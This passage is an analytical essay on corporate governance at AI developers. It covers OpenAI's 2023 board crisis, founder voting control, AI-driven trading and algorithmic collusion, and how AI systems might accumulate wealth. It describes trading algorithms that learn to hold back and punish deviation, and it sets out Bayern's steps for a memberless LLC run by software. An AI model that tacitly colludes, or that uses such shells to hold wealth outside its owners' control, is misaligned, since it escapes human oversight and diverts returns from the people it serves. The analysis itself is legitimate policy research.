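In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later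 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

The directors had full legal authority to do what they did, but they lost because the company could not function without people who disagreed with them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, builds a general argument on this episode. "Amoral drift" is Hart and Zingales's name for the way market pressure, which in their account comes through takeovers, gradually strips companies of their social commitments. Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $100 because it is holding back a profitable but dangerous product, and a bidder who plans to release it offers $120. A shareholder with 50 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and her choice has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds. She may therefore sell even if she would give up $1,000 to prevent the release. A founder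 with a majority of the votes can refuse the bid.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people by weakening ordinary shareholders while giving a large stake in future profits to "superstakeholders", meaning scarce employees and the technology giants that supply computing power. These groups can push a company toward profit without casting a vote. Anthropic's trust has a related weakness, because the large shareholders who can sue its trustees have no reason to do so when the trustees permit an unsafe but profitable strategy.

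The argument fits the events of 2023 well, but one crisis is weak evidence for a general rule. Some employees may also have acted more out of loyalty to Altman than concern for their equity. The argument would apply differently to an AI-run firm. If AI systems did the research, human staff would have little leverage in threatening to resign, while suppliers of chips and data centers would keep theirs. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without facing a staff revolt.

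Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry more about the investors. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who decide how much of other people's profit to sacrifice. Their precedent is Unilever's purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided to end a license to sell the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

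Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the months after the decision, though it had other troubles at the time. Fried told Fortune's Catherina Gioino that he sees the same pattern at OpenAI (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). The directors who distrusted Altman left, Altman stayed, and many safety researchers departed. Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because its investors had the power to abolish the trust, and that power would discourage the trustees from going too far. He said this in June 2026, before the founders received their special share.

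OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

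These powers are strong, but nearly all of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, suggesting that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission.

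Outsiders have had little success enforcing OpenAI's mission in court. Musk, an early donor with more money for a legal fight than almost anyone, sued the company for allegedly betraying its nonprofit purpose, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

### Whether founder control gets worse with age

The finance evidence is more favorable to dual-class companies when they are young. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compared technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, the dual-class companies did better than their peers by roughly 19 percentage points, and those with one class of stock did worse by 2.4 points. According to Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reports, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about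 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

Three years is too short to show what happens when a founder stays too long. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed American dual-class companies for much longer in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). These companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but less some six to nine years later. In the same year Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses. At least seven years after listing, those with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses.

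Neither comparison proves that founder control causes the decline. Investors give the best terms to founders of the most promising companies, which would explain a good start, and exceptional companies tend to become more ordinary over time. A company that agrees to a sunset clause may also be better run in other ways. Still, the findings would make sense if a founder's talent is worth most early on, and if the risk that she uses the company for her own ends grows as she sells her shares but keeps her votes.

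That explanation would be bad news for shareholders in an AI-run firm. If AI makes nearly all the decisions, the founder's skill as a manager hardly matters, however young the company is, and her votes mainly determine whose wishes the AI serves.

### What insulation protects

The argument for insulating AI developers from shareholder votes is that shareholders may punish caution. A company that delays a dangerous model loses revenue, and its shareholders could replace the board with one that would release the model. Leaders with a secure voting majority or the backing of a sympathetic trust can delay the release without being voted out.

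A dispute in February 2026 gives some support to the idea that leaders matter. Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense over limits on military use of its AI, at great commercial risk. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the more elaborate structure for protecting its mission. LexBlog attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction rather than the corporate form. Anthropic's founders resisted months before they had their special share, so they evidently didn't need it then.

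Protection from shareholders does not protect a company from its rivals, either. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. It wants the whole industry to slow down together and will not slow down alone. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes but are still in a bind close to the one Critch described.

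The argument against insulating leaders from shareholder votes is that it protects reckless leaders as well as careful ones. When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, Musk already controlled both companies. The price may have been fair to everybody, but he had influence on both sides, like the controlling owners in Berle and Means who sell their own property to their company. Zuckerberg's decision to build data centers instead of paying out more cash may also turn out well, but if it doesn't, Meta's other shareholders can't reverse it by voting.

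Outside shareholders can't be relied on to keep a company safe, since many would prefer faster releases. They are better at checking leaders who enrich themselves or direct the company toward their own ends. A founder's permanent voting majority removes shareholders' pressure to cut corners, but also their protection against self-dealing. A sunset clause, or a trust that outsiders can abolish by a large majority, would preserve more of that protection while giving leaders some years of freedom.

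### How short a step it is to rule by a few

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty people controls the AI. Fewer people than that already hold voting control at the leading developers. One person can decide nearly any shareholder vote at Meta or SpaceX, and two can at Alphabet. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, and if the trust decides by simple majority, three trustees can choose most of the board.

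The people who control the votes at these companies still depend on others. Customers can leave, courts can void a deal, and employees can refuse to cooperate, as they did at OpenAI. The founders also own shares, so they still gain and lose along with other shareholders. For now, a founder who controls Meta's votes has far less power than that committee.

Automation could close much of the gap between formal and practical control without any change to the votes. If a developer's model specification requires its AI to follow the company's official decisions above all others, whoever controls the board would also command the AI workforce, and would no longer need to persuade thousands of employees. No one would have to break a law or amend a charter. Anthropic's Class F share would still expire only when enough founders had left, regardless of how much of the company's work AI was doing.

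## Does selling shares still discipline a company when AI does the trading?

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sell. Selling takes no money out of the company, because the buyer pays the seller. It pressures managers only if a lower share price hurts them or the company. At a company run by people, a low price makes new capital more expensive, reduces pay that depends on the shares and may attract a hostile bidder. AI could weaken all these effects and also take over the decision to sell.

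### What a low share price costs

Suppose a company worth 100 raises 10 by selling new shares. The new investors then own 10 out of 110, or 9 percent. If the company's value has halved because shareholders were selling, the new investors get 10 out of 60, or 17 percent, for the same money. The existing owners, including the founder, give up nearly twice as much of the company's future profits. But if the company can take the 10 from its own earnings, they give up nothing at either price, so a threat to sell puts no pressure on them.

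Whether a company needs outside money depends on how fast it wants to grow. A company with 100 of capital that earns 30 a year can grow by 30 percent using its own profits. To grow by 50 percent, it needs another 20 from investors or lenders. Competition reduces investors' power by discouraging companies from paying dividends, but it also gives them some power when it pushes a company to grow faster than its profits allow, because the company then has to keep them interested. Investors lose that power once the company's profits cover everything it wants to build.

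In an AI-run firm, a fall in the share price would mostly stop affecting the manager's pay. A chief executive with $10 million in stock loses $5 million when the price halves, but an AI manager owns no stock. A low price also makes it harder to recruit people with shares, which matters little to a company that hires hardly anyone. Owners could restore the incentive by instructing the AI to raise the share price, but that would reward any method of raising it. In a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander imagined automated companies hacking the stock market, or taking it over and setting every share price to infinity.

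A takeover needs a low share price and enough votes to replace the managers. If a badly run company trades at 50 but would be worth 100 under better managers, a bidder who buys all of it for 65 gains 35. At Anthropic, however, the founders could use their special share to outvote a bidder who had bought every other share.

Even if the AI never disobeyed anyone, selling shares would therefore put almost no pressure on an AI-run firm if the firm paid for its growth from profits, its AI managers had no stake in the share price, and a founder held most of the votes.

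### How much AI developers still need investors

Alphabet and Meta come closest to this description because they have long paid for most of their expansion from advertising profits and their founders have voting majorities. OpenAI is far from it. It will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

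In a July presentation, OpenAI put its shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If OpenAI covered it all by selling shares at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would own about 18 percent of the company. At half that valuation, they would own about 31 percent.

Investors have already used this power. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised money at $1.25 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had received only about $11 billion by November 6, Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports. The lower valuation costs existing owners little, since $20 billion now buys about 1.6 percent of the company instead of 1.4 percent. The $10 billion cut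 from the target matters more, because it would have covered nearly three months of this year's cash shortfall.

The investors' main worry was slow growth. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Huxiu. Such pressure protects shareholders' money, but it also pushes a company to release products and automate faster, which would probably speed up the race that Critch describes.

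Anthropic looks much closer to funding itself. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it took in $3.93 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 and spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets. These figures are partly misleading because Anthropic rents most of its computing power. It has $630 billion in computing contracts, 70 percent of which it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

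*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) explains that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. A company can take in more cash than it spends and still depend on investors if it has promised to grow much larger than its profits allow.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
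| Cash flow | Expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 | Generated about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Latest sale of shares | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion by November 6 | About $117.6 billion in November |
| Spending commitments for computing | Over $665 billion | $630 billion to roughly $800 billion |

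The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), and both operating losses come from Dina.

Anthropic raised the $117.6 billion through its public offering and a private sale at the same price. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the new investors got just under 8 percent of the company. If the company had been worth half as much before the sale, they would have got between 14 and 15 percent for the same money.

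Investors have the most power just before such a sale. Anthropic's market value has since slipped to about $1.4 trillion, but the company keeps the money it raised, and shareholders who leave now can only sell to other investors. Tully expected Anthropic's reserves to end the year well above $200 billion, so it may not need to sell shares again for some time. SpaceX also has cash in reserve after raising $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

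A company that needs outside money does not necessarily need ordinary shareholders. Anthropic announced that the buyers in its $26.0 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC company. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, and the shares they bought carry no votes in ordinary circumstances. A supplier can gain overall even if it loses money on the shares. If it invests $1 billion, loses $200 million on the shares and makes an extra $300 million selling chips to the company, it gains $100 million. AI-run firms that financed one another in this way could ignore selling by the public for much longer.

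### Who decides to sell

Computers already do much of the trading, but estimates of how much depend on what is counted. Hedge funds that trade by algorithm accounted for about 27 percent of share trading in 2017, according to figures cited in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's 2023 slides for *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. This figure is old and leaves out brokers who use algorithms to carry out other people's orders.

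For owners, it matters more whether a person still makes the trading decisions. Older algorithms mostly carried out people's decisions, for example by splitting a large sale into small orders. Newer ones increasingly make the decisions themselves, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) or language models, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes.

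Some funds let AI choose their shares. One of the best known opened in October 2017, used IBM's Watson to choose American companies and trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years. Its record is weak evidence about today's much more capable systems, but it shows that a fund can let AI choose shares before the AI is good at it.

An index fund must hold every company on its list, so it has no stock-picking to hand over to AI. Suppose a saver distrusts one company that makes up 3 percent of her fund. If she withdraws $1,000, the fund sells $30 of that company and $970 of all the others. Even if millions of savers did the same, the prices of good and bad companies would fall together, and the distrusted company's managers would face no more pressure than those of any other company.

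### A crash that told managers nothing

On May 6, 2010, an algorithm following its instructions helped cause one of the fastest market falls on record. According to the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, a large investor sold 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to protect its shares against a fall. The contracts were worth over $4 billion.

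According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time. It finished within 20 minutes. This rule was flawed because high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. If real buyers and sellers trade 1,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 90 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 10,000, it sells 900, even though no new buyers have appeared. Fast traders did pass contracts among themselves like this during the crash.

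The major indices were already down more than 4 percent that day. They fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted by TraderPlanet. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices more than 60 percent away from what those securities had traded at moments earlier. The futures market recovered after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.

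The algorithm was not the only cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the shock from futures to shares.

The share prices that collapsed in the episode did not reflect how well the companies were managed. The collapse also cost the companies almost nothing, because they don't raise capital in the few minutes before prices recover. Selling disciplines managers only if the price falls because of something they did and stays low long enough to matter, and selling faster brings about neither condition.

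### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Prices can also react too little to bad news. In the 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which two AI speculators know what an asset is worth. Other participants trade at random or ignore such information, and a market maker sets the price. If the speculators compete hard, their orders push the price toward the true value and use up their advantage. If both trade cautiously, the price stays wrong for longer and both earn more.

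The speculators use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimated earnings from each possible order in each situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, and it updates the table with each result. The speculators cannot communicate, and their instructions don't mention cooperation. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and a run ended only when neither speculator had changed its strategy for a million periods.

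When there was little random trading, the speculators' profits were about 10 percent higher than under competition, which was about three-quarters of the way to those of a perfect cartel. To find out how, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order that moved the price. The speculators ignored a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one they punished what looked like cheating by trading aggressively for about two periods, which hurt both, and then became cautious again. When the researchers stopped the speculators from seeing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

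With a lot of random trading, the speculators instead earned extra profits because a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", made them both too cautious. Suppose an aggressive order gains 30 or loses 20 with equal probability, while a cautious one always gains 3. The aggressive order earns more on average, at 5. But an algorithm that loses 20 on its first try may rate the order so low that it rarely tries it again. An algorithm that is lucky at first keeps using the order and soon learns its true value. Since only bad luck has a lasting effect, the algorithms end up using aggressive orders too little.

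Either kind of caution would protect bad managers. Suppose a company trades at 100 but informed traders know it is worth 50. If competition among them pushed the price down to 55, the owners would have to give up 15 percent of the company to raise 10. If the traders held back and the price stopped at 70, the owners would give up only 12.5 percent. The traders would have reduced the penalty for bad management without agreeing to do so.

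The columnist Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counted 322 uses of variants of the word in a paper that denies any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point, and the word matters in law because a prosecutor would normally look for an agreement, but the price is equally wrong under either description.

A better reason for doubt is that the algorithms took so long to learn, in runs of about 20 million to 50 billion periods. At one period per second of normal trading hours, 20 million periods is more than three years and 50 billion is over 8,000 years. Real markets would change long before then. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of earlier work, also notes that some Q-learning results disappeared when noise was added, and that better learners might find collusion harder to maintain because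 they experiment more.

Newer algorithms learn much faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), two simulated companies set prices with a newer method and could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or a little over two trading days at one period per second. The algorithms learned punishments that made it unprofitable for either company to undercut the other for one period in only 36 percent of the simulations. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also finds retaliation against a forced price cut, and surveys several other studies in which deep-learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level.

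*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) finds that even algorithms that don't plan ahead can drift into cooperation, because their trial-and-error learning becomes statistically linked. It also finds that suitable market rules can prevent this.

Most of these studies concern product prices, and all of them use algorithms far simpler than today's language models. They make it plausible that AI traders will sometimes keep information out of prices, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in a real stock market with thousands of participants.

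### What an AI seller passes on

Even if markets work well and a saver's AI is completely loyal to her, it still matters what she has asked for. If she has given it only a target return, it will sell its shares in a company that is losing money and keep its shares in one that makes money by lying to its suppliers. It may buy more if it finds that the lying is profitable. It also has no reason to object if the board stops listening to shareholders, unless it expects the company to stop paying them.

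She could instead tell her AI to avoid companies that lie. It would then sell, but investors who care only about returns would buy at a small discount. Suppose this lowers a company's market value from 100 to 99. To raise 10 by selling new shares, the existing owners would then give up 9.17 percent of the company instead of 9.09 percent. That difference is too small to change anyone's behavior. A much larger group of sellers could have a significant effect, especially if the remaining buyers had little money or wanted a big discount for taking the risk.

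Managers can therefore infer from selling that investors expect to earn less, but not why. Selling protects cash-flow rights better than it controls a company's conduct. Better AI advisers could weaken that control further, because they would be quicker to buy shares that other people sell on principle.

### Copies on both sides of the trade

A market can be more accurate than its individual investors if they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 AI investors each have a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether a company is in trouble. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same information, they will all be right or wrong together, so the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that a market that handles independent errors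 well may not handle shared ones.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly under stress, making shocks worse. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how the financial sector uses AI.

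Similar traders may also find it easier to collude by holding back their trading. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They compare a shared underlying model to a supplier that coordinates customers who never speak to each other.

The danger is greater if the managers are also copies of the same model. If a manager overlooks a flaw in its plan, the company's investors may overlook it too, and nobody sells. The company could also test its announcements on a copy, just as it could test ballot proposals on AI voters. If it wanted to divert money from dividends to expansion, it might discover that investors tolerate a 12 percent dividend cut but sell at 13 percent. It would then cut dividends by 12 percent, and the threat to sell would prevent only larger cuts.

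This predictability has some benefit for owners. A threat to sell works only if managers believe it, and managers who can run a copy of their investors' AI would know when the threat is real. Obvious misconduct might then become rarer, as long as the company still needs a good share price. Savers could get more protection by using an AI from a different developer than the company's, with information that doesn't come from the company, so that managers couldn't predict when it would sell.

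## Do the returns go to shareholders or to the AI systems?

Shareholders who neither vote nor sell may still be paid, but much of the wealth that AI creates may go to others, including AI systems. Wealth that existing owners fail to capture in this way is called value leakage. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that leakage would shrink the human share of the economy even if people owned all the capital at the start and the change was entirely peaceful.

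### How owners of everything could lose their share

The argument begins with how a new technology changes which assets are valuable. Before the industrial revolution, capital mostly meant farmland, and its returns varied little. Factories, canals and railways were riskier but paid far better and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. AI could similarly make computing power, or the AI systems themselves, worth far more than most of what people own now.

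Owners could protect themselves by buying a little of everything, but stock indexes mostly cover established companies, and new companies account for much of the growth in an economic revolution. Outsiders find it hard to invest in start-ups, and a start-up that grows from its own profits may never offer them shares.

Private companies make up well under a fifth of the market's value, as Philip Trammell noted, but their share of its growth could be much larger. Suppose listed companies are worth 90, private ones are worth 10, and a saver owns 1 percent of every listed company through a fund. If the listed companies double in value and the private ones grow twentyfold, her wealth doubles, but her share of the whole market falls from 0.9 to 0.47 percent. Her fund can buy the private companies once they list, but it will pay the higher price.

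Owners also lose value when they cannot tell what their capital is worth to the people or machines that use it. Suppose a data center has three spare servers, and three AI-run businesses each want one for a day. A server is worth $100 to the first business, $70 to the second and $40 to the third. An owner who knew this could charge each business the full amount and collect $210. If she has to set a single price, she earns the most at $70, which brings in $140. The first business keeps $30 of value, and the third goes without a server.

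Feudal landlords came close to charging the full amount, because everybody knew roughly what a field would yield. Nobody knows in advance what a new kind of business can do with a server, and the AI running the business will know more than the server's owner. If the first business spends its $30 on its own servers, the value that the original owner failed to collect grows outside that owner's control.

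### What leakage adds up to

Suppose people own every existing firm, the economy grows from 1 to 10, and those firms take 60 percent of the new value. New firms that people don't own take the rest. People then own 6.4 of the 10 (1 + 0.6 × 9), or 64 percent. When the economy grows tenfold again, the new firms from the first round count as existing firms too. The existing firms again end up with 64 percent of the total, but people own only 64 percent of those firms, so the human share falls to 41 percent (0.64 × 0.64).

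| Part of new value that existing firms take | Human share after one tenfold rise | After two | After three | Human wealth after three, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 973 |
| 90% | 91% | 83% | 75% | 754 |
| 60% | 64% | 41% | 26% | 262 |
| 50% | 55% | 30% | 17% | 166 |

People become enormously richer in every case, as the essay predicts. It also claims that owners must capture 100 percent of new value to keep their position, since losing even 1 percent compounds. That is true in the very long run, but at 99 percent capture the economy would have to grow tenfold about 77 times before the human share fell by half. The danger comes from losing a large share of new value. The essay offers no data for its guess that incumbents today capture less than half.

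The calculation also assumes that people own none of the new firms. If people own 90 percent of each new wave of firms, their overall share is 96 percent after the first tenfold rise and 94 percent after the second, and it never falls below 90 percent. Growth that goes to new firms instead of old ones is therefore a loss to humanity only to the extent that AI systems own the new firms.

### What happened to the landowners

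The main historical evidence for the argument is the decline of the landed aristocracy. When industrialization began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. British data only partly support this. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) uses probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, to track the wealth of holders of hereditary titles. Their wealth fell substantially, but they remained rich. The decline did not begin until the period between the two world wars, well over a century after the first factories, and the study found no link between it and the price of farmland.

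This timing makes it doubtful that new forms of capital were the main cause. If factories had ruined the aristocrats by making land a poor investment, their wealth should have fallen earlier and followed farmland prices. The top 1 percent's share of wealth in England also fell, from 73 percent in 1892 to 20 percent in 1992, so something was reducing industrial fortunes as well as landed ones, relative to total wealth. War and taxes are plausible causes. Aristocratic estates were smaller when inheritance taxes were higher, but the study attributes this more to tax avoidance than to families passing on less.

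During the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, the gentry of Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire largely kept their wealth by moving it from land into safer investments. But this did not keep them among the richest people in Britain. By the late 1920s, most of the country's millionaires took an active part in running businesses.

When the essay appeared on an online forum, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that still have titles, and that most of the old landowning class is no longer visible. The probate study has a similar limitation because it follows people with titles, not all descendants of landowners. Still, it is good evidence that a group can lose its dominance and stay wealthy for generations. For shareholders who care more about income than influence, the comparison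 is fairly reassuring.

### If the owners' AI founds the new firms

People can own AI, whereas landowners did not own the industrialists who overtook them. Another reader of the essay imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers worked only to enrich them, in which case the aristocrats would have kept their share.

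An owner with loyal AI could similarly tell it to find the best new opportunities and start companies in her name. She would not have to understand the new economy, because her AI would understand it. The data center might still charge the first business too little, but the $30 would belong to that business's human owner.

This reply defeats the argument if loyal AI is as capable as any other AI and nobody takes property by force. If loyalty slows a company down, reinvestment pressure works against loyalty. The essay accepts that companies have little direct reason to build AI with long-term aims of its own, since AI that follows instructions is more useful to them. It expects independent AI to come from mistakes, malicious people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

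The reply is about people as a group, so individual shareholders could still lose out. A saver whose fund doesn't invest in the new companies would become poorer relative to the people whose AI founded them.

### Who captures the gains now

At present, value leaks from ordinary shareholders mostly to other people and other companies:

| Who gains | How | Can an ordinary shareholder get a part of it? |
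|---|---|---|
| Founders, staff and early investors | Shares they held before the company listed | Only of growth after the listing |
| Customers | Prices below what the AI is worth to them | Yes, if the customer is a listed company |
| Suppliers of chips, computing and power | High prices and long contracts | Yes, since many of them are listed |
| AI systems | Money that no person can claim | No |

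Anthropic's listing shows how much can go to early shareholders. At the listing price, each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion, and existing shareholders owned over 92 percent of the company's value. Index investors already had a small indirect share of the AI boom, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

Suppliers have a claim on much of the money that AI developers will earn. Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to spend over $600 billion on computing. This is future revenue for the suppliers rather than profit, because chips and data centers are expensive to build. The developers have to pay their suppliers before they can pay out profits to shareholders, and both still make operating losses. So far, their shareholders have gained from higher share prices rather than from profits paid out to them.

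Customers' gains are harder to measure because they do not appear in the developers' accounts. In Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, a year's use of GPT-6 Sol cost $104, and the business made about $13,900. A real customer with those results would have paid the developer less than 1 percent of the profit. The Stockholm café, by contrast, often cannot cover its AI's fees.

AI systems legally keep none of the returns. Under current law, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*).

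### How software could hold wealth anyway

A cryptocurrency wallet is the simplest way around this. Whoever has the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it, and a program can store the key. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without a bank or a financial tie to any existing person. Such software would possess money without legally owning it, so it could not sue if someone copied the key and emptied the wallet.

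Shawn Bayern, a law professor, also found a way to give software most of the practical benefits of ownership. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can set most of its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides.
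3. She transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company without members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue. Nobody would have cash-flow rights in it, so its profits would go wherever the program sent them. It would still have to obey the law, and the state could dissolve it. The program would also have to hire a lawyer when the company needed one, since a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default.

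Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Bayern answers that the founder could set up two LLCs and make each a member of the other before she withdraws, so that each still has a member. Corporate law prevents companies from using such circular ownership to control their own votes, but LLC laws generally don't. Bayern (2019) also asks how an LLC without members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. One permissive state might be enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal rules to the state where it was formed.

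In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the technique works and considers it extremely dangerous. He expects software-controlled companies to be most successful in crime, since nobody can imprison a program. He considers it virtually impossible for any one government to regulate such companies, because most American states at the time registered companies for a fee without finding out who controlled them, and companies could move elsewhere to avoid regulation.

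Scherer may be right about how a court would treat a company that openly had no members. But Bayern's alternatives would be hard for a court to police, and a program with a cooperative human member would be even harder to detect.

These legal shells alone do not explain how AI could come to own much of the economy. Someone has to fund the first one and give up any claim to the money, which few investors have a reason to do. A shell that then earns the same return as everyone else keeps the same share of the world's wealth. Shells would become important if AI managers kept diverting money into them from the companies they run, or if the shells grew faster than companies with human owners.

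### Laws against AI ownership

AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that the American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, meaning the ability to have rights and duties. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Tennessee's law, adopted in April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy.

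These laws change little for now, because AI already had no such rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI as a person later. More states may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, and *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a similar plan in Kentucky.

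The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, and would void its appointment as a company's director, officer or manager. A Missouri bill contains similar bans, according to a summary from the state's House of Representatives. Ohio probably won't pass any AI regulation before the end of the year (Trau, 2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

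The four existing laws would probably not stop Bayern's technique, because the LLC owns the property and the AI only decides what to do with it. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not settle whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* reports that Utah and Tennessee even allow companies that run on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Ohio's ban on AI controlling property might reach further, but it would not apply everywhere an LLC can be formed.

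The Ohio bill also assigns the wealth that an AI generates to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", and a company counts as a person. If a company rents its AI from a developer, the developer is responsible for development and the company for deployment and operation. A court would presumably favor the company, but shareholders would be safer if the bill did so explicitly.

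### Proposals to pay AI

Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, which they think would make people safer. They illustrate the reason with a game between humanity and an AI with different goals. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

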